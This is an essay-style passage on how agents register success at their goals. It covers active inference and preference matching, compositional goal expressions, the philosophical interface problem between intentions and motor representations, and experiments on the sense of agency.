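The result also depends on how finely the agent describes the outcomes. Suppose the diner's model distinguishes four kinds of pizza that she likes equally, each with a preference of 0.225, while salad keeps its 0.1. A guaranteed margherita has a risk of ln(1 ÷ 0.225), or 1.49 nats. A café that brings salad half the time, and otherwise picks one of the four pizzas at random, has a risk of 0.51. The diner would choose an even chance of salad over a pizza she is happy with, because the guaranteed margherita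 gives the other three pizzas no probability. Grouping the four pizzas under one label removes this particular problem, so the mapping affects which plan looks best as well as whether the agent recognises success.

Telic states handle both examples better. Suppose all plans with at least a 0.9 chance of pizza are equally good under some goal. The theory measures how far a plan is from the *nearest* member of that class, again using Kullback–Leibler divergence. A plan that guarantees pizza belongs to the class whatever the topping, so its distance is zero. The café with the 0.8 chance is about 0.037 nats away.

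### How defenders of active inference reply

Da Costa and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears as preferences become sharper. They set each preference in proportion to e^(*β* × reward), where *β* controls how strongly the agent favours the better outcome. With a reward of 1 for pizza and 0 for salad, a *β* of 2.2 gives the original preference of 0.9, and doubling *β* to 4.4 raises it to 0.988. The café that always serves pizza now has a risk of 0.012, against 0.39 for the one that might bring salad. A café with a 0.988 chance of pizza would still have a lower risk than the one that always serves it, but only by 0.012. As *β* grows without limit, every plan with the lowest risk also maximises expected reward. If several plans maximise expected reward, the agent picks the one that leaves the most options open.

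This answers the objection for an agent with a clear-cut goal by making its preferences behave more like a predicate, with all the probability on successes and none on failures. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding. Even then, the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to choose the best action only when planning one step ahead, because it averages over later actions that the agent would have no reason to take. A newer version, which assumes that the agent will also choose well later, works for any finite number of steps.

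Defenders can also point out that expected free energy includes *ambiguity* as well as risk. Ambiguity penalises states that produce unpredictable observations. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) argues that active inference therefore aims for the inputs that are most probable under the agent's model, rather than matching a target distribution. Similarly, *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) concludes that when observations are uncertain rewards, active inference favours actions that make the rewards less variable.

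Whether counting ambiguity leads the diner to choose certain pizza depends on how her model represents the uncertainty, even if her preferences concern only what she sees on her plate. If the model treats the dish as a hidden state that the plate reveals perfectly, there is no ambiguity, and the less reliable café still wins with a total of 0.044 against 0.105. If the model treats being at that café as the state and the dish as random variation in what the state produces, the ambiguity is 0.500, which raises the café's total to 0.545, and certain pizza wins. The cafés, odds and preferences are the same in both cases, so the appeal to ambiguity works only for some models.

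A broader defence is that active inference includes rival theories as special cases. According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), expected free energy reduces to information gain if the agent has no preferences, and other simplifications give other familiar principles. But a theory that can express a sensible goal still needs a way to pick the right preferences. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) compares active inference with an economic model of an agent that has limited capacity to process information. Under the paper's assumptions, the preferences in the two theories agree only if utility is linear or if active inference lets each agent have its own utility function. According to the paper, the second option is hard to reconcile with the philosophy behind active inference.

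Matching might also be useful in its own right. When people choose between an option that wins 90 percent of the time and one that wins 10 percent of the time, many pick the worse option on about a tenth of trials. They then win 82 percent of the time, whereas always choosing the better option would win 90 percent. Millidge and colleagues show that a divergence objective produces the same behaviour, and suggest that the extra exploration may be worthwhile when the odds can change. That is a plausible defence of matching as a way to learn, but someone who wanted pizza and got salad still hasn't succeeded.

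### Where do the preferences come from?

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri write in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) that researchers have paid "hardly any attention" to how the preference distribution should be specified. They say that someone generally has to specify it in advance.

They tested four ways of doing so with simulated agents that had to cross a nine-square grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. *Hard* preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while *soft* ones spread it over several according to distance. Some agents had intermediate goals, with a different preferred square for each step. All the agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents without intermediate goals were less reliable, and soft preferences worked slightly better for them than hard ones. But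 the agents without intermediate goals tried more routes and learned more about the grid, so they might cope better if something blocked a path.

The experiment shows that the form of a preference affects how well an agent pursues a goal. It doesn't test whether the agent can recognise success, because each agent could observe exactly which square it was on. Outside the grid, an agent has to infer its state, and Torresan and colleagues note that minimising risk leads to the goal only to the extent that the agent's beliefs reflect the environment. If the diner's model classifies a cheese tart as pizza, a plan that brings her the tart will have low risk, and she will believe it worked.

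Agents can also learn their preferences. Sajid and colleagues describe agents that come to prefer the outcomes they find they can achieve, and add that the result may look "reward minimising" from the perspective of reinforcement learning. A diner who learned this way and kept getting salad would come to prefer it. The divergence would fall because she had, in Searle's terms, changed the goal to fit the world, even though she never got what she originally wanted.

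*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) makes a related criticism of active inference. It objects to combining the desired distribution and the agent's model of the world in a single function, and calls this the root of several problems. The risk term, however, keeps predicted and preferred outcomes separate and compares them before the agent acts, like the comparison that lets someone reaching for a cup reject a bad command.

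### Goals as expressions

An agent could check whether a goal is true of a situation instead of measuring how close the situation is to the goal. Abel and Ho compare goals to sentences, which have a *syntax* (rules for combining their parts) and a *semantics* (what they mean). A listener can understand "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" from its words and their arrangement without having seen the chase. Similarly, a runner can combine the goals of running the Boston marathon and avoiding injury into a new goal, which will lead to different training.

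Researchers whom Abel and Ho describe have built systems for combining goals with *and*, *or* and *not*. The mother's goal then becomes a short expression:

(Ana has a slice OR Ben has a slice) AND NOT (Ana has a slice AND Ben has a slice)

If only Ben has a slice, the first bracket is true and the second is false. NOT makes the second true, so the whole expression is true. If both children have slices, both brackets are true, but NOT makes the second false, so the whole expression is false. The situations that count as success don't have to resemble each other or any stored example.

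This does well on the test of changing the goal. The mother needs only two mappings, one to detect whether Ana has a slice and one to detect whether Ben does. By rearranging the expression, she can use them to check all 16 sets of situations that two features allow, including the two that no single template can represent. The final comparison of "true" with "true" is still a formality, because evaluating the expression has already determined whether the goal is met.

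Some goal languages also include words for time, such as "eventually" and "until", so an expression can be true of a sequence of events. This helps with the actor who spits out his pizza. A test for eating a slice could require that the agent bites into it, swallows each mouthful, and continues until none is left. The actor's first bite satisfies the start of the test, but he never completes it. The woman on the pavement completes it, provided she remembers the earlier bites.

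The expression determines how the truth of the whole depends on basic terms such as "Ana has a slice", but a separate detector must check whether Ana has one, and its mistakes can carry through to the verdict. Suppose each child's detector is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent. The verdict on "exactly one" is then right about 90.5 percent of the time, including the cases where both detectors are wrong and their errors cancel out. If the goal is for all ten guests to have a slice, ten such detectors would correctly report success only about 60 percent of the time.

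The semantics that Abel and Ho develop in most detail also differs from a satisfaction condition. They propose that in reinforcement learning, a goal's meaning is a ranking of ways of behaving, and two sets of rewards mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. Such a ranking is useful for deciding what to do, but it can leave success undefined. Suppose a man finds one slice in the fridge and believes it is his. Eating it ranks first under both "eat my slice" and "eat a slice", and his other options might rank in the same order too. But if his flatmate secretly swapped the slices, eating this one achieves only the second goal.

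Rewards can also accumulate without any progress toward the goal. In one of their examples, a marathon runner stays motivated by trying to beat the previous day's time. Suppose she gets a point for every minute she is faster than the day before and loses nothing for being slower. She could then alternate between 250 and 245 minutes, collecting five points every second day without ever reaching her target of four hours (240 minutes). Deducting a point for every minute she is slower prevents this, because the gains and losses cancel out. But her points then measure her progress since she started, so she still has to compare her time with 240 minutes to know whether she has succeeded.

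A true-or-false verdict is also of little use during a movement. As the woman on the pavement lifts the slice to her mouth, "I have eaten a slice of pizza" is false when the slice is 30 centimetres away and still false when it is 2 centimetres away. Guiding her arm requires a target that it can get closer to, and the expression doesn't contain one.

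## How does an intention fit with the representations that guide movement?

The lecture notes *The Interface Problem* use an example to show that two kinds of representation can guide a single action. A man notices that his tea is going cold and decides to drink it. He grasps the mug and lifts it, and his mouth opens just as the rim arrives. His *intention* is a goal that he has settled on and can reason with. Like the goal "I have eaten a slice of pizza", it can't guide his arm. A *motor representation* prepares and guides small actions such as reaching, grasping and lifting.

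If someone intends to drink tea but reaches for the sugar bowl, the intention fails. Usually the intention and the motor representation guiding the movement agree, too often for luck to explain it. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, call the task of explaining this agreement the *interface problem*. They find it hard because they think the two representations have different formats.

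### Why think the formats differ?

Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that some motor representations represent outcomes. If they all specified only joint angles, they could hardly agree or disagree with an intention to drink tea. You grasp something with ordinary pliers by closing your hand, and with reverse pliers by opening it. Researchers have found signs of motor activity that go with the grasping in both cases, although the hand movements are opposite. Other studies found different activity for similar grasping movements, depending on whether the object was going to be eaten or put down.

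The argument that intentions and motor representations differ in format rests on what people find easy or hard. Someone with a route drawn on a map can quickly count how often it crosses the river, while someone with written directions may find it easier to list the landmarks. Similarly, people judging whether a picture shows a left or a right hand make more mistakes when the pictured position would be awkward for a real hand. A comparable task with rotated letters produces no such effect. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, can do both tasks but don't show this difference between hands and letters. They see the same pictures and answer the same questions as everyone else, so a difference in content is an unlikely explanation.

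Intentions seem free of such bodily limits. In another of Butterfill and Sinigaglia's examples, a person intends to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours but has not chosen which ones. They take this as a sign that intentions have a *propositional*, or sentence-like, format.

### When do two outcomes match?

Butterfill and Sinigaglia call the agreement they want to explain *matching*. Two collections of outcomes match in a given context if the occurrence of one would normally constitute or cause the other, at least in part. Bringing the mug to his lips would normally help cause the man to drink the tea, so those outcomes match, but grasping the sugar bowl doesn't match drinking the tea.

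This is a relation between outcomes in the world, so the representations of those outcomes don't need to share a format. They don't need to resemble each other either, which suits a goal that many situations can satisfy. The man could use his left hand or a straw, and either would match the same intention.

The definition is also quite permissive. Grasping the mug matches an intention to drink the tea, but also an intention to pour it down the sink. Because of the word "normally", the outcomes can match even if the action fails. If the mug is empty, the man's hand has done everything the motor representation specified, but he hasn't drunk any tea. So even if the outcomes match perfectly before he acts, he still has to check afterwards whether he has done what he intended.

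The definition leaves open what could keep the two representations matched. Whatever does this must in effect be sensitive to which movements normally lead to which results. Butterfill and Sinigaglia consider two natural explanations and reject both.

The first possibility is that the intention and the motor representation have a common cause, such as the sight of the mug. But people often plan things that nothing in front of them suggests, or see a mug and decide to leave it alone.

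The second is a process that links the two by their content. The intention could reliably produce a suitable motor representation, or a comparator could check one against the other. Butterfill and Sinigaglia liken the comparator to someone who is given written directions and a line on a map and must say whether they describe the same route, without following either. That person would have to translate one into the other's format. They object that nobody knows how the brain would carry out such a translation, or even how to investigate it. They admit that this doesn't show that no translation takes place.

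### Slips and anarchic hands

Sometimes an intention and the representations that guide movement don't match. In 1981 the psychologist Donald Norman collected examples of *action slips*, in which people do something they didn't intend. One person at a salad bar had picked up some croutons to eat and a five-dollar bill to pay with. He rested the hand with the croutons on his tray, put the money in his mouth, and tasted it before he stopped.

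His hand seems to have moved well. A comparator that checked the predicted movement against the felt one might have found no error, since the bill arrived where the hand was taking it. To notice the slip, he had to compare what he had done with what he had meant to do. He did that only after the bill was in his mouth, so the slip also suggests that people don't always check the motor representation against the intention before they move.

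In *anarchic hand syndrome*, a patient's hand makes complex, well-executed movements towards a goal that the patient doesn't have, and may interfere with what the other hand is doing. Patients accept that the hand is theirs and are bewildered by what it does, but they can't stop it. So noticing a mismatch between an intention and a movement isn't enough to correct it.

*The Interface Problem* also discusses *apraxia*, a disorder in which people can perform simple actions but fail at more complex ones built from them. One patient could use a fork, a razor and a toothbrush, but ate cereal with the fork and put toothpaste on the razor. In one form, patients struggle most when gesturing on a spoken command and may do best when holding the actual object. This could mean that the route from words to movement is damaged while the route from objects to movement still works.

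These cases are good evidence that intentions and motor representations can conflict. They are weaker evidence that the two differ in format, because two plans in the same format can also conflict.

### Intentions that point to a movement

Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own solution tries to do without translation. When someone points at a map and says "Follow this route!", the instruction *defers* to the map to determine which route is meant, instead of describing the route. Similarly, a surgeon might imagine performing a delicate grip and think "Do that!" Here "that" refers to a type of action, and a motor representation determines which type. She can reuse this concept of the action later without imagining the grip again, just as a traveller can keep thinking about a route after putting away the map.

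Deferral explains how an intention could be *about* the same grip as a motor representation without describing the grip. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, object that the intention still has to defer to the right motor representation, just as a speaker has to point to the right line on a map. To pick out that representation, the agent seems to need the translation between intention and motor representation that deferral was supposed to avoid. Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, shares this worry and adds that nobody has explained what deferral is, beyond giving examples that involve pointing.

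A defender could reply that the surgeon doesn't need to search, because she acquired the concept from one particular motor experience, and that experience fixed what the concept refers to. This seems right about reference, but it doesn't explain how thinking "Do that!" next month will set off the correct movement.

Deferral seems more promising as an account of how success is checked than of how action is launched. If the surgeon intends only to do *that*, and her motor system can detect whether the grip happened, she can find out whether she succeeded without translating anything. But what "that" refers to has to be fixed before she acts. If it referred to whichever motor representation happened to be guiding her hand, every smoothly executed slip would count as a success. Deferral also covers only part of most intentions. The man at the table wants to drink his tea while it is still warm,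 but his motor representation of lifting a mug specifies neither tea nor warmth.

### Concepts tied to a motor schema

In their alternative, first published in 2017, Mylopoulos and Pacherie distinguish concepts of actions that a person has only watched from *executable action concepts*, which come from performing the action. A figure skating fan may know exactly what a triple salchow is, but she has no executable concept of it unless she can do one.

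Each executable concept has a learned link to a *motor schema*, a stable outline of a type of action with some values left open. A schema for reaching might leave open the distance to the target, the speed of approach and the angles of the elbow and arm. When the man's intention includes his concept of reaching, it activates the schema. Attention selects the mug, and visual processing supplies the missing values.

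The intention therefore doesn't settle every detail. Mylopoulos and Pacherie favour the view that it biases the motor system towards a range of suitable movements, and that perception and context settle the remaining details. In one experiment they describe, people reached for matchboxes of two familiar British brands, one 25 percent larger than the other. Their knowledge of the brands affected their grip. They opened their hand wider for a shrunken copy of the larger brand than for a real box of the smaller brand, although the two were the same size.

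Critics say that the problem has only moved. An executable concept must suit reasoning and a motor schema must suit movement, so Shepherd asks how the two connect. Ferretti and Zipoli Caiani (2019), in *Solving the Interface Problem Without Translation*, also object to both proposals so far, arguing that each entails the translation it aims to avoid.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie can reply that a learned association isn't a translation. A dog can learn to expect food when a bell rings without translating the bell. Christensen (2020), in *The skill of translating thought into action*, finds association too limited, because it can link only representations that already exist, while skilled people fluently produce actions they have never performed before. The open values in a schema answer part of this objection. If each of the four values for reaching had ten settings, one association would cover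 10,000 different reaches. But if the man's wife warns him that the handle is loose, her warning has to affect the force of his grip, and he may have no stored association between loose handles and that force.

For checking, Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe three levels of intention, each of which monitors the action in its own way:

- A *distal* intention, such as the plan to have a proper breakfast before work, is responsible for keeping the action in line with the person's reasons for it.
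- A *proximal* intention, such as drinking this tea now, monitors the immediate goal in the situation as the person perceives it.
- A *motor* intention controls the fine details, usually automatically.

In an experiment by Umberto Castiello and colleagues, people reached for a target that sometimes jumped while their hand was moving. They adjusted their reach without trouble but didn't become aware of the jump until almost half a second later. The lowest level can evidently correct an error before the person is aware of it.

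This division fits the salad bar case well, since the movement could pass at the motor level and fail at the proximal one. But the learned link from concept to schema serves to start movements, such as drinking. When the man puts down his mug, he has to get from what he felt and saw to the judgement that he has drunk his tea, and the link doesn't automatically work in that direction.

### One intention in two formats

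Shepherd thinks that avoiding translation was a mistake. On his view an intention can lead a "double life", with some of its content in a propositional format and some in a motor format. The first part lets a person reason about the action, and the second communicates fairly directly with the processes that carry it out. (Chiara Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, proposes something close to this. She identifies a set of genuine intentions that represent actions in as much detail as some motor representations do.)

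His evidence comes from experiments in which people move a cursor towards a target on a screen without seeing their hand. The experimenters rotate the feedback so that the cursor appears 45 degrees away from the hand's true direction. In a 2006 study by Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer, participants made a few reaches before the experimenters told them about the rotation and how to cancel it by aiming to one side. They hit the target straight away, but their reaches then drifted off target even though they knew the right strategy.

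Suppose, for example, that the cursor always appears 45 degrees to the right of the hand's direction. The prediction error is the angle between where the person aims and where she sees the cursor, and the goal error is the angle between the cursor and the target.

| Stage | Aim | Hand | Cursor | Prediction error | Goal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learns of the rotation | 45° left | 45° left | On target | 45° | 0° |
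| Her reaches drift | 45° left | 50° left | 5° left | 40° | 5° |
| She adjusts her aim | 40° left | 45° left | On target | 40° | 0° |

On her first informed attempt she succeeds completely, but the cursor isn't where she aimed, so her motor system goes on correcting and her later attempts drift off target. Shepherd quotes a review in which Samuel McDougle and colleagues call this kind of recalibration "completely insensitive to task success". In a later study, Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry gave people 320 trials instead of 80. By the end, participants had almost eliminated their errors, and some reported that they had changed their aim to counteract the drift.

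People respond differently to prediction errors and goal errors, and of all the evidence on the interface problem, this bears most directly on checking. Combining the propositional and motor formats in one intention wouldn't merge the check for one kind of error with the check for the other.

It is less clear that the experiments support the double format itself. Shepherd relies on a 2016 study by Kevin Day and colleagues, in which the automatic learning was strongest around where each person most often said they were aiming, and weaker further away. He infers that the conscious intention must specify the aim in a form that the motor system can use. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that the results show only that intentions and the motor system interact closely. A separate process that converted the aim into motor terms would presumably produce the same pattern.

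Shepherd also faces the objection that the two halves of an intention need an interface of their own. He accepts that connecting them may take translation, but thinks that people learn to translate as they learn concepts for their own movements, and that combining formats is a problem for all of cognitive science. This reply is fair, but as Christensen points out, once people can translate between the formats, it is no longer clear why an intention needs both.

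### Action concepts in a motor format

Ferretti and Zipoli Caiani try to remove the gap between intentions and motor representations. They claim that executable action concepts are represented in the same motor format as the outcomes of actions. On their view, intentions contain these concepts and so partly share a format with motor representations. *On the Interface Between Action Concepts and Intentions to Act* (Zipoli Caiani and Ferretti, 2021) also treats these concepts as symbolic items within propositional intentions.

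In *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, Chen (2025) summarises the evidence for their view. When people reached for rods labelled "long" or "short", the words affected their arm movements. Reading verbs for actions of the hand, foot or mouth activated the corresponding motor areas of the brain, and hearing sentences about actions changed activity in the motor system.

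These findings show that words and movements influence each other, but not that they share a format, since good translation between two formats would also make activity in one affect the other. Chen suspects that a translation is already implicit in the idea that the motor system can represent some propositional content.

If the claim is right, one part of checking would be easy, because the "grasp" in the man's intention could be compared directly with the grasp he performed, in the same format. But only part of the intention is in that format. The other parts, such as "tea", "mine" and "before it gets cold", don't describe ways of moving a hand, and they include much of what decides whether he succeeded.

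### Do formats have to be the same?

Most participants in the debate so far agree that a difference in format is an obstacle, but Christensen denies that it is much of one. A street map combines lines with written names, and people use both together. According to many theories, working memory, which holds information for current use, also combines visual and verbal material.

The boundary between thought and movement may also be less sharp than the interface problem suggests. In one experiment, people opened drawers and turned over cups while memorising the letters underneath. Their memory suffered, as expected if planning the movements used some of the same working memory. Christensen also describes a patient, DF, whose brain damage left her unable to recognise objects by sight. She could grasp things with normal skill but had trouble choosing the useful part to grasp, such as a handle.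 Choosing where to hold an object therefore seems to depend partly on the system that recognises what it is.

He then separates two meanings of "translation". *Narrow* translation produces approximately the same content in another format, as when a sentence about a route becomes a line on a map. *Broad* translation produces content that is related in an appropriate way. Turning "drink the tea" into a reach of a certain speed and direction is broad translation, because a description of that reach wouldn't mean the same as "drink the tea". Broad translation fits the definition of matching much better, since matching requires only that one outcome would normally bring about the other.

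Christensen argues that broad translation needn't be mysterious or too demanding. The brain doesn't have to connect every possible thought with every possible movement, and it can build the connections gradually, starting in childhood with simple actions. One possible mechanism is that links between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active at the same time. Christensen sketches how translation might develop without showing that it does, but the sketch weakens the argument that translation should be avoided because nothing is known about it.

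Even if he is right, translating an intention is easier when starting an action than when checking whether it succeeded. To start drinking, the man needs to find only one movement that would normally work. To tell that he has drunk his tea, he may have to recognise a way of drinking it that he never planned. If he burns his hand on the mug and his wife holds it to his lips instead, he fulfils his intention to drink the tea but not his motor representation of lifting the mug.

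### A match that comes about by accident

Chen argues that an outcome can be an accident even when an intention and a motor representation match each other and the outcome fits both. In Chen's example, John intends to go down on one knee to propose marriage. As he reaches his beloved, stress gives him cramps, which lower him smoothly to his knee. He doesn't notice the cramps. His motor representation of kneeling is normal and registers no disruption, so as far as he can tell, he knelt.

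Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, because the right result comes about in the wrong way. Mylopoulos and Pacherie discuss an earlier version in which John simply goes weak with emotion. They suggest that many such cases are not actions because no motor intention produced the movement. In Chen's version, the motor representation is present but the result is still an accident, and Chen concludes that all four solutions fail to explain what makes an action intentional.

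This conclusion doesn't quite follow. John has a suitable motor representation, but the cramps cause his movement, so Mylopoulos and Pacherie could still say that the representation didn't produce it. A case in which the motor representation itself set off the cramps would be harder for them to answer. Chen proposes that we stop looking for the right causal chain and say instead, as Wu does, that intentions bias actions. But an intention could presumably also bias a movement by accident.

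The example counts more strongly against the idea that a person can check success by comparing outcomes. John is on one knee, as he intended, and the descent felt as he expected, so there is no goal error or prediction error. Like the student who passed the course without earning it, he got the outcome he wanted but not by his own effort. A doctor who saw the cramp could tell this better than John could.

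## What do experiments show about how people register success?

John believed that he had knelt by his own effort because kneeling felt like something he was doing. Psychologists call this the *sense of agency*, the experience of causing an action or its effect. It differs from registering success, since someone can feel fully in control of a dart that misses the board. But in experiments on agency, people report on what seems to be the result of a comparison, and some experiments also vary whether people reach a goal. A second group of experiments turns arbitrary pictures into goals and tests whether people learn from them as they would from a reward.

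### Feeling in control without moving

According to the comparator account of agency, people feel that they caused a movement when its predicted sensory consequences match the actual ones. In 2008 Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen argued that the account explains neither the feeling of agency nor the judgement of agency, which can differ. For example, someone who flicks a light switch just as the power fails may feel that she has put out every lamp in the house, then see the dark street and judge that she hasn't. Synofzik and his colleagues proposed that the brain weighs several cues to produce the feeling, and that conceptual processes then turn it into a judgement.

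In *A Metacognitive Model of the Feeling of Agency over Bodily Actions*, Carruthers treats Daniel Wegner's 2004 "helping hands" experiment as the most serious problem for the comparator model. Each participant stood with her arms by her sides while a helper, hidden behind a screen, reached forward under them so that the helper's hands appeared roughly where hers would be. The helper heard instructions through headphones, such as to make the OK sign with both hands. Some participants heard the same instructions, while others heard nothing or an instruction for a different movement. Those who heard the matching instructions reported more of a feeling of agency over the helper's hands, although they hadn't moved and so had no obvious reason to predict any sensations of movement.

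A defender of the comparator could say that they imagined the gesture and tensed their muscles slightly, which would produce a prediction after all. Wegner's group tested this by having some participants copy the gesture with their arms still at their sides, and others tap their legs. Copying raised the ratings. Tapping made no difference compared with having no instruction, even though a person who taps her legs should predict taps and then see an OK sign. (If the ratings were already low without an instruction, though, they had little room to fall.)

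Carruthers had earlier defended the comparator as the whole explanation, partly because the alternative from Synofzik's group seemed impossible to refute. Researchers could fit that theory to any result if they were free to choose the weights on the cues afterwards. Later versions of the theory were more specific, and Carruthers came to accept that the comparator is not enough on its own. The resulting model has two cues: how smooth the action is, which depends on the match between predicted and actual sensations, and whether the outcome fits the person's prior intention. A mismatch in either weakens the feeling of agency.

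These cues are close to the absence of a prediction error and the absence of a goal error, and it seems right to distinguish them. Carruthers also distinguishes the second cue from the check that guides an arm to a cup, because the cue concerns what the person intended beforehand, not a target position for the body. The model explains why John felt that he had knelt by his own effort, since both cues were present. The helping hands result is harder to explain, because the participants had heard an instruction but presumably had no intention of making an OK sign. To account for their ratings, the model has to treat a heard instruction as an intention. The model also doesn't solve the pizza problem, because Carruthers describes the second cue as the "fit" or similarity between an intention and an outcome, and a successful meal needn't resemble the one a person had in mind.

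In the helping hands experiment, the instruction was a sentence and the outcome was something participants saw, so they must have converted one into the other. They may have turned the words into a mental picture of the gesture, or recognised the gesture and matched its name to the instruction. Wegner's results fit both explanations. A variation might show which they did. If the helper makes an OK sign with the palm facing inwards, the feeling of agency should be weaker if participants picture the palm facing away, but unchanged if they match names.

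### Movements and what they bring about

The same finger movement can ring a doorbell or turn on a light. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, distinguish a *narrow* sense of agency, over the finger movement, from a *broad* one, over events such as the bell ringing. (Mark Schram Christensen is a neuroscientist, not the Christensen who defends translation between formats.) They complain that researchers shift from one to the other. The comparator began as a mechanism for predicting how movements affect the body's own senses. A copy of the command to press may be enough to predict the feeling in the fingertip, but predicting the ring also requires knowing what the button is wired to.

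Most goals, including eating pizza, fall into the broad category. Christensen and Grünbaum put all the standard experiments there too, because in them researchers ask people about cursors, sounds and images on screens. Hardly any experiments have been about the movement itself.

For the narrow sense, they prefer a simpler explanation, that the motor command alone can produce the feeling of moving. If the feeling came from a match between prediction and feedback, a person whose body was moved by somebody else should sometimes feel that she moved it herself. They tried to create this illusion in two experiments with healthy participants and failed. They admit that null results don't demonstrate anything, and a comparator theorist could say that the passive movements never produced the right prediction. But if the simpler explanation is right, the feeling of moving carries no information about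 success, because the command is the same whether or not the hand reaches its target.

Their history of the comparator also shows that the confusion between predictions and goals is fairly recent. Donald MacKay's models, from the 1950s onwards, compared sensory states with *intended* states and did not include predicted sensations. In 1987 Christopher Frith described several kinds of error that a monitor might catch. In one, a man goes to the bathroom to brush his teeth and washes his hands instead. In another, he pushes a door marked "ziehen", the German for "pull", and it stays shut even though he has made exactly the movement he intended.

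Several later experiments test whether people's sense of control depends on the movement or the outcome. Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025) review them in *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* and find that the results conflict. In a 2015 study by Wen and colleagues, people pressed keys to move a dot quickly to a target while the computer delayed the dot and ignored some of their commands, which sometimes helped them reach the target. When the delay was long, people felt more in control if they reached the target, even though the dot had not followed all their commands. Oishi and colleagues had people steer a cursor to a target that kept changing colour. People rated their control higher when they arrived while the target was the right colour, whatever the delay.

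Metcalfe and Greene found nearly the opposite in 2007. Their participants moved a cursor to touch targets travelling down a screen. In the ordinary game, participants' ratings of control rose with the share of targets they hit. The experimenters then added "turbulence" to the cursor, or made targets behave as if the cursor had touched them when it hadn't. In these versions, the ratings depended on how closely the cursor matched the hand's movements, regardless of how many targets participants seemed to have hit.

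These players may still have registered the free hits. They were asked how much control they had, and a person can see that a target has gone without taking credit for it, like the student who passed because of his professor's protest. Ratings of control depend on both whether the outcome occurred and whether the person brought it about. People may weigh these differently depending on the game, which would explain some of the conflict.

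Charalampaki and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison. Forty people used a lever to play a virtual game in which they swung a ball on a rope around a pole to knock over a target behind the pole. In one of the two throws in each trial, the computer altered either the movement on the screen or the ball's path, and hid the ball for about 200 milliseconds after its release so that a jump in its position wouldn't reveal the change. The players then chose the throw they had felt more control over and rated their confidence in that choice.

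On average, participants' confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well for movements and for ball paths. In exploratory analyses, people whose confidence tracked their accuracy well in one condition weren't reliably better at this in the other, and the brain's electrical activity differed between conditions. The researchers cautiously suggest that the two kinds of information contribute through different processes. The lack of a reliable correlation between conditions is weak support for this, because with 40 people, a true correlation of 0.3 would miss the usual significance threshold slightly more than half the time.

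### Do people allow for a poor view?

Someone checking whether she has met a goal would ideally know both what she observed and how far to trust it. A father who finds an empty plate and sauce on the dog's muzzle needs to know how reliably the sauce shows that the dog ate the food. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* (Constant, Salomon and Filevich, 2022) tested whether people's ratings of agency take into account how far they can trust what they observed.

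Participants moved a hidden index finger while an infrared tracker drove a virtual hand on a screen. The virtual hand moved with the real one on a quarter of the trials and lagged by 70, 100 or 200 milliseconds on the rest. Participants rated their agency from 1 to 6. The scene was bright on some trials and so dim on others that the virtual hand was hard to see. In a separate task, participants made two movements, chose the one that felt more under their control, and rated their confidence. Dim light made those choices about 10 percentage points less accurate, so it did make the signal less reliable.

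The researchers considered two ways people might produce a rating. People could report just the mismatch they perceive, *x*. Or they could also estimate the noise in that signal, *σ*, and discount the mismatch accordingly, for example by reporting *x* ÷ *σ*. A perceived mismatch of 2 would then be reported as 2 when the noise is 1, but as 1 when the noise is 2.

Among the 40 people in the analysis, agency ratings fell as the delay grew, but more gently in dim light. The fitted slopes imply that a 200-millisecond delay lowered ratings by about 2 points in bright light and 1.2 points in dim light. Although this looks like discounting, the model without any estimate of noise explained the agency ratings better when Constant and colleagues compared full computational models. Confidence ratings behaved differently.

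Poor light could flatten the ratings even if people make no allowance for it, because the scale has two ends. Suppose that in a clear view someone would answer 6, the top of the scale, and that dim light shifts her impression up or down by 2 with equal probability. She can't answer 8, so she answers 6 half the time and 4 half the time, and her average is 5. In the same way, a clear 1, the bottom of the scale, becomes an average of 2. The gap between the two averages shrinks from 5 points to 3, although she never considered how dim the light was. This is only one possible mechanism, but it shows why the researchers needed the models as well as the slopes.

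If the result holds more widely, a feeling of "I did that" doesn't indicate how good the evidence for it is. A person would have to judge their confidence separately. The experiment involved only a moving hand and delays of up to a fifth of a second, so the result may not apply to a goal like eating a slice of pizza.

### What comes out of the comparator?

A thermostat takes in temperatures and outputs "on" or "off". Nobody could tell from the word "on" whether it had compared the temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

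The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that the experience of acting is entirely perceptual, and appeals to the idea that forward models produce mock sensations. Briscoe (2011), in *The Elusive Experience of Agency*, replies that this argument is incomplete. Even if both inputs to the comparator are in a perceptual format, its output might not be, because the brain can convert one format into another, as it does when it turns the sight of a cup into a reach. So Prinz also has to show that the comparator's output is a sensation when it becomes conscious.

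There are at least two other ways to describe what it sends on. It could be a feeling of agency that belongs to none of the senses, or only a quietening of the sensations a person causes herself, in which case there is no separate feeling of acting. Briscoe thinks there is little reason to accept the first proposal without experimental measures, and that the second would fit Prinz's view.

He adds that the check's first output is not conscious. Someone who walks to the shop while thinking about work may monitor every step without experiencing any of it as an achievement. Whether a match reaches awareness depends on attention and on how quickly the action ends. Experiments that ask for ratings therefore measure a late product of the check, already affected by attention and the wording of the question.

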